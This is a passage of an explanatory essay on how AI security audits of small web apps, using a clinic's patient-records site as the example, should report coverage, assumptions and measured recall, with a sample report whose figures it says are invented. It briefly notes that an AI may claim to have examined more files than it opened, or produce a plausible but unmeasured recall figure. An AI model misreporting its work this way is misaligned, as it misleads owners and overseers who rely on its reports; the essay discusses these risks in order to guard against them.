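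Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. The developer can plant only mistakes they can think of, and will probably make most of them with a small change in one place. A real flaw may depend on how several files work together, and models find such flaws less often. If the audit's recall for the original flaws were only half as high, at 35%, 9 of them would remain instead of 2. Having another AI plant the flaws would take less work, but it might choose the kinds of mistake that AI audits already recognise.

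Error seeding is also useful when the audit finds only the planted flaws. The formula then estimates that the site has no hidden flaws, which is too optimistic. Applying Bayes' rule with the measured recall gives a better estimate. If 60% of similar sites have exactly one serious flaw and the audit wrongly flags 30% of sound sites, a recall of 70% leaves a 39% risk of a serious flaw after a clean result. Across the interval for recall, that risk ranges from 13% to 58%. Ten planted flaws therefore can't show that the clinic's site is secure, but they can expose a very poor audit. If the AI found only one of the ten, its clean result would be weak evidence that the site is secure.

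The clinic owner can't seed errors alone, and a developer with a day to work on the site could instead test the access rules directly. Error seeding makes more sense for a company that runs thousands of audits. An app-building service could plant a few flaws in copies of several hundred apps, with their owners' permission, and publish the share of each type that the audit found. The clinic owner would then get a figure based on similar apps without arranging anything.

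### The clinic's verdict, rewritten

"Your app looks secure" could become the report below. All its figures are invented.

| | |
|---|---|
| Result | Could not determine whether patients' records are private. The audit found no serious flaw in the code, but it could not see the database's access rules. |
| Before you open the site | Ask a developer to log in as one test patient and try to read, change and delete another test patient's record. |
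| Examined | All 46 code files, for attacks by strangers, patients and receptionists |
| Not examined | The live database, the hosting account and staff passwords |
| Assumed | Patients may see only their own records. Receptionists may see appointments but not complaints. The server has no special access to the database. |
| Flaws missed in tests | On 60 similar sites, this audit found 140 of 200 known serious flaws. It found 22 of the 40 that let one user read another's records. |
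| Repeated runs | Three runs found no serious flaw. All three may have missed the same one. |
| Applies to | The version of 4 December 2026, audited the same day with the model named in the attached log. Repeat the audit after any change. |

An owner who reads only the first two rows learns that the most important question is unanswered and how to get it answered. The rest is mainly for the developer, but the owner can check two of the three assumptions.

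The report gives no overall probability that the site is secure, because nobody has a reliable base rate for small clinics. A single percentage would also leave out the main reason for doubt, which is that the AI could not see the database rules.

Some of these entries must not come from the model's own account of its work, because an AI can state that it examined 46 files when it opened only 30. The software around the model should therefore produce the list of files from its log. OpenAI's worked example has a similar safeguard, which requires findings to refer to files that the scanners inspected and stops the review if coverage is incomplete.

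An owner using an ordinary chatbot can still ask it what it examined, what it could not see and what it assumed. The answers may be incomplete, but they can reveal an obvious gap, such as missing database rules. The owner should not ask for the chatbot's recall, because the chatbot has probably never measured it and may produce a plausible number anyway. Anthropic's terms warn that detail can make an output look accurate when it is wrong, so a report with all the right headings could mislead an owner more than one vague sentence would.

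### Objections to a report like this

Many owners won't read the report. Most people in the experiment with AI agents overlooked the security disclaimer. This is a good reason to put the open question and the next step first and keep everything else short. The service can also act on an incomplete result without relying on the owner to read the report. Lovable already shows a warning when someone tries to publish certain apps with critical findings, and a workspace can block publication. It could do the same when an app stores personal data and the audit could not determine who can read it. Owners might click through the warning, but they would have to choose to do so.

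A report should leave out any warning that would be the same for every app, or move it to the terms, because people have learned to ignore disclaimers that are always the same. If a line such as "AI can make mistakes" appears under every verdict, good or bad, it can't help anyone tell the two apart. A report should still state that the audit could not see the database rules, because that warning would disappear if the owner gave the AI access to them.

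Numbers can make weak evidence look precise, and percentages did not help people judge an AI's medical answers. Counts such as "22 of 40" are better than "55%" because they show how small the test was. The 95% interval for that result is about 38% to 71%, which a developer may want to see but the owner doesn't need. A test on 60 other sites also may not represent this one, which is a more serious problem. The report can list those sites, but that doesn't remove the doubt. If they were very different from this one, it is better to give no number.

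The hardest objection to answer is that vendors have little reason to write such reports. A company that admits to missing three flaws in ten may lose customers to one that shows a green tick and no figures. Vendors do publish measurements that make their products look convenient. Lovable, for example, reports that a feature that remembers users' past decisions reduced ignored findings by about 20%. That figure covers findings that users set aside, not flaws that the scanner missed.

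Some parts of a better report would take vendors little work. OpenAI and Anthropic already record coverage and versions for developers, and could show everyone a summary. Vendors will probably need outside pressure to report recall. Independent researchers could test the products on the same apps, and large customers with security staff could demand the results before buying. A regulator or an insurer could require a common format, so that vendors would not look worse for being candid. Until something like that happens, an owner should assume that if a report gives no recall figure, nobody has measured the audit's recall on similar apps.

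### When the report should send the owner to a person

An AI audit may well be enough for a web page with opening hours and no login. The report should recommend a human expert when a missed flaw could seriously harm someone, especially someone who had no say in relying on an AI. That includes any system that handles health records, payment details or identity documents, moves money, or must keep users with different roles from seeing each other's data.

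The owner also needs expert help if the audit leaves unclear who can read private data, if it reports a serious flaw that the owner can't confirm, or if repeated audits give conflicting results about one. After a repair to a login or an access rule, someone who knows how to attack these protections should test it.

The clinic meets several of these conditions, and it may have a problem that no audit would solve. Lovable's terms forbid customers to enter payment card numbers, health information covered by HIPAA (the US health privacy law) or other sensitive data unless their plan or a separate agreement allows it. Lovable adds that its standard service is not designed to provide regulatory-grade safeguards for such data. If the clinic used Lovable, the owner would need to settle this before paying for a security test. If an audit found a field for medical complaints, the report could mention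 the restriction. The owner might also remove the field and ask patients about their complaint by phone, which would leave less data to expose.

An expert can ask the owner who should be able to see what, read the live settings, and attack a copy of the site from several test accounts. They can also tell the owner which findings matter and check the repairs. They may find flaws that remained after AI audits and fixes, as happened with the dental practice's app. A hired expert may also accept responsibility in a contract for doing the agreed work properly, whereas AI companies accept very little responsibility under their standard terms.

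Aikido, a service that Lovable can connect to an app, is an option between having an AI read the code and hiring a human tester, and it is cheaper than the human. Its AI agents attack the running app with real requests. Lovable says Aikido confirms every problem it reports with a real attack, so a non-expert should see few false alarms. A clean result from Aikido should still come with a statement of what was tested, like any other clean result.

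Human experts also miss flaws, and their clean verdicts can be as vague as an AI's. The owner should therefore agree with the expert in advance on the questions to answer, starting with whether one patient can read or change another's record, and ask for a written list of what was tested and what was left out. An expert who spends a day on those questions may help the clinic more than one who spends it running a general scanner.
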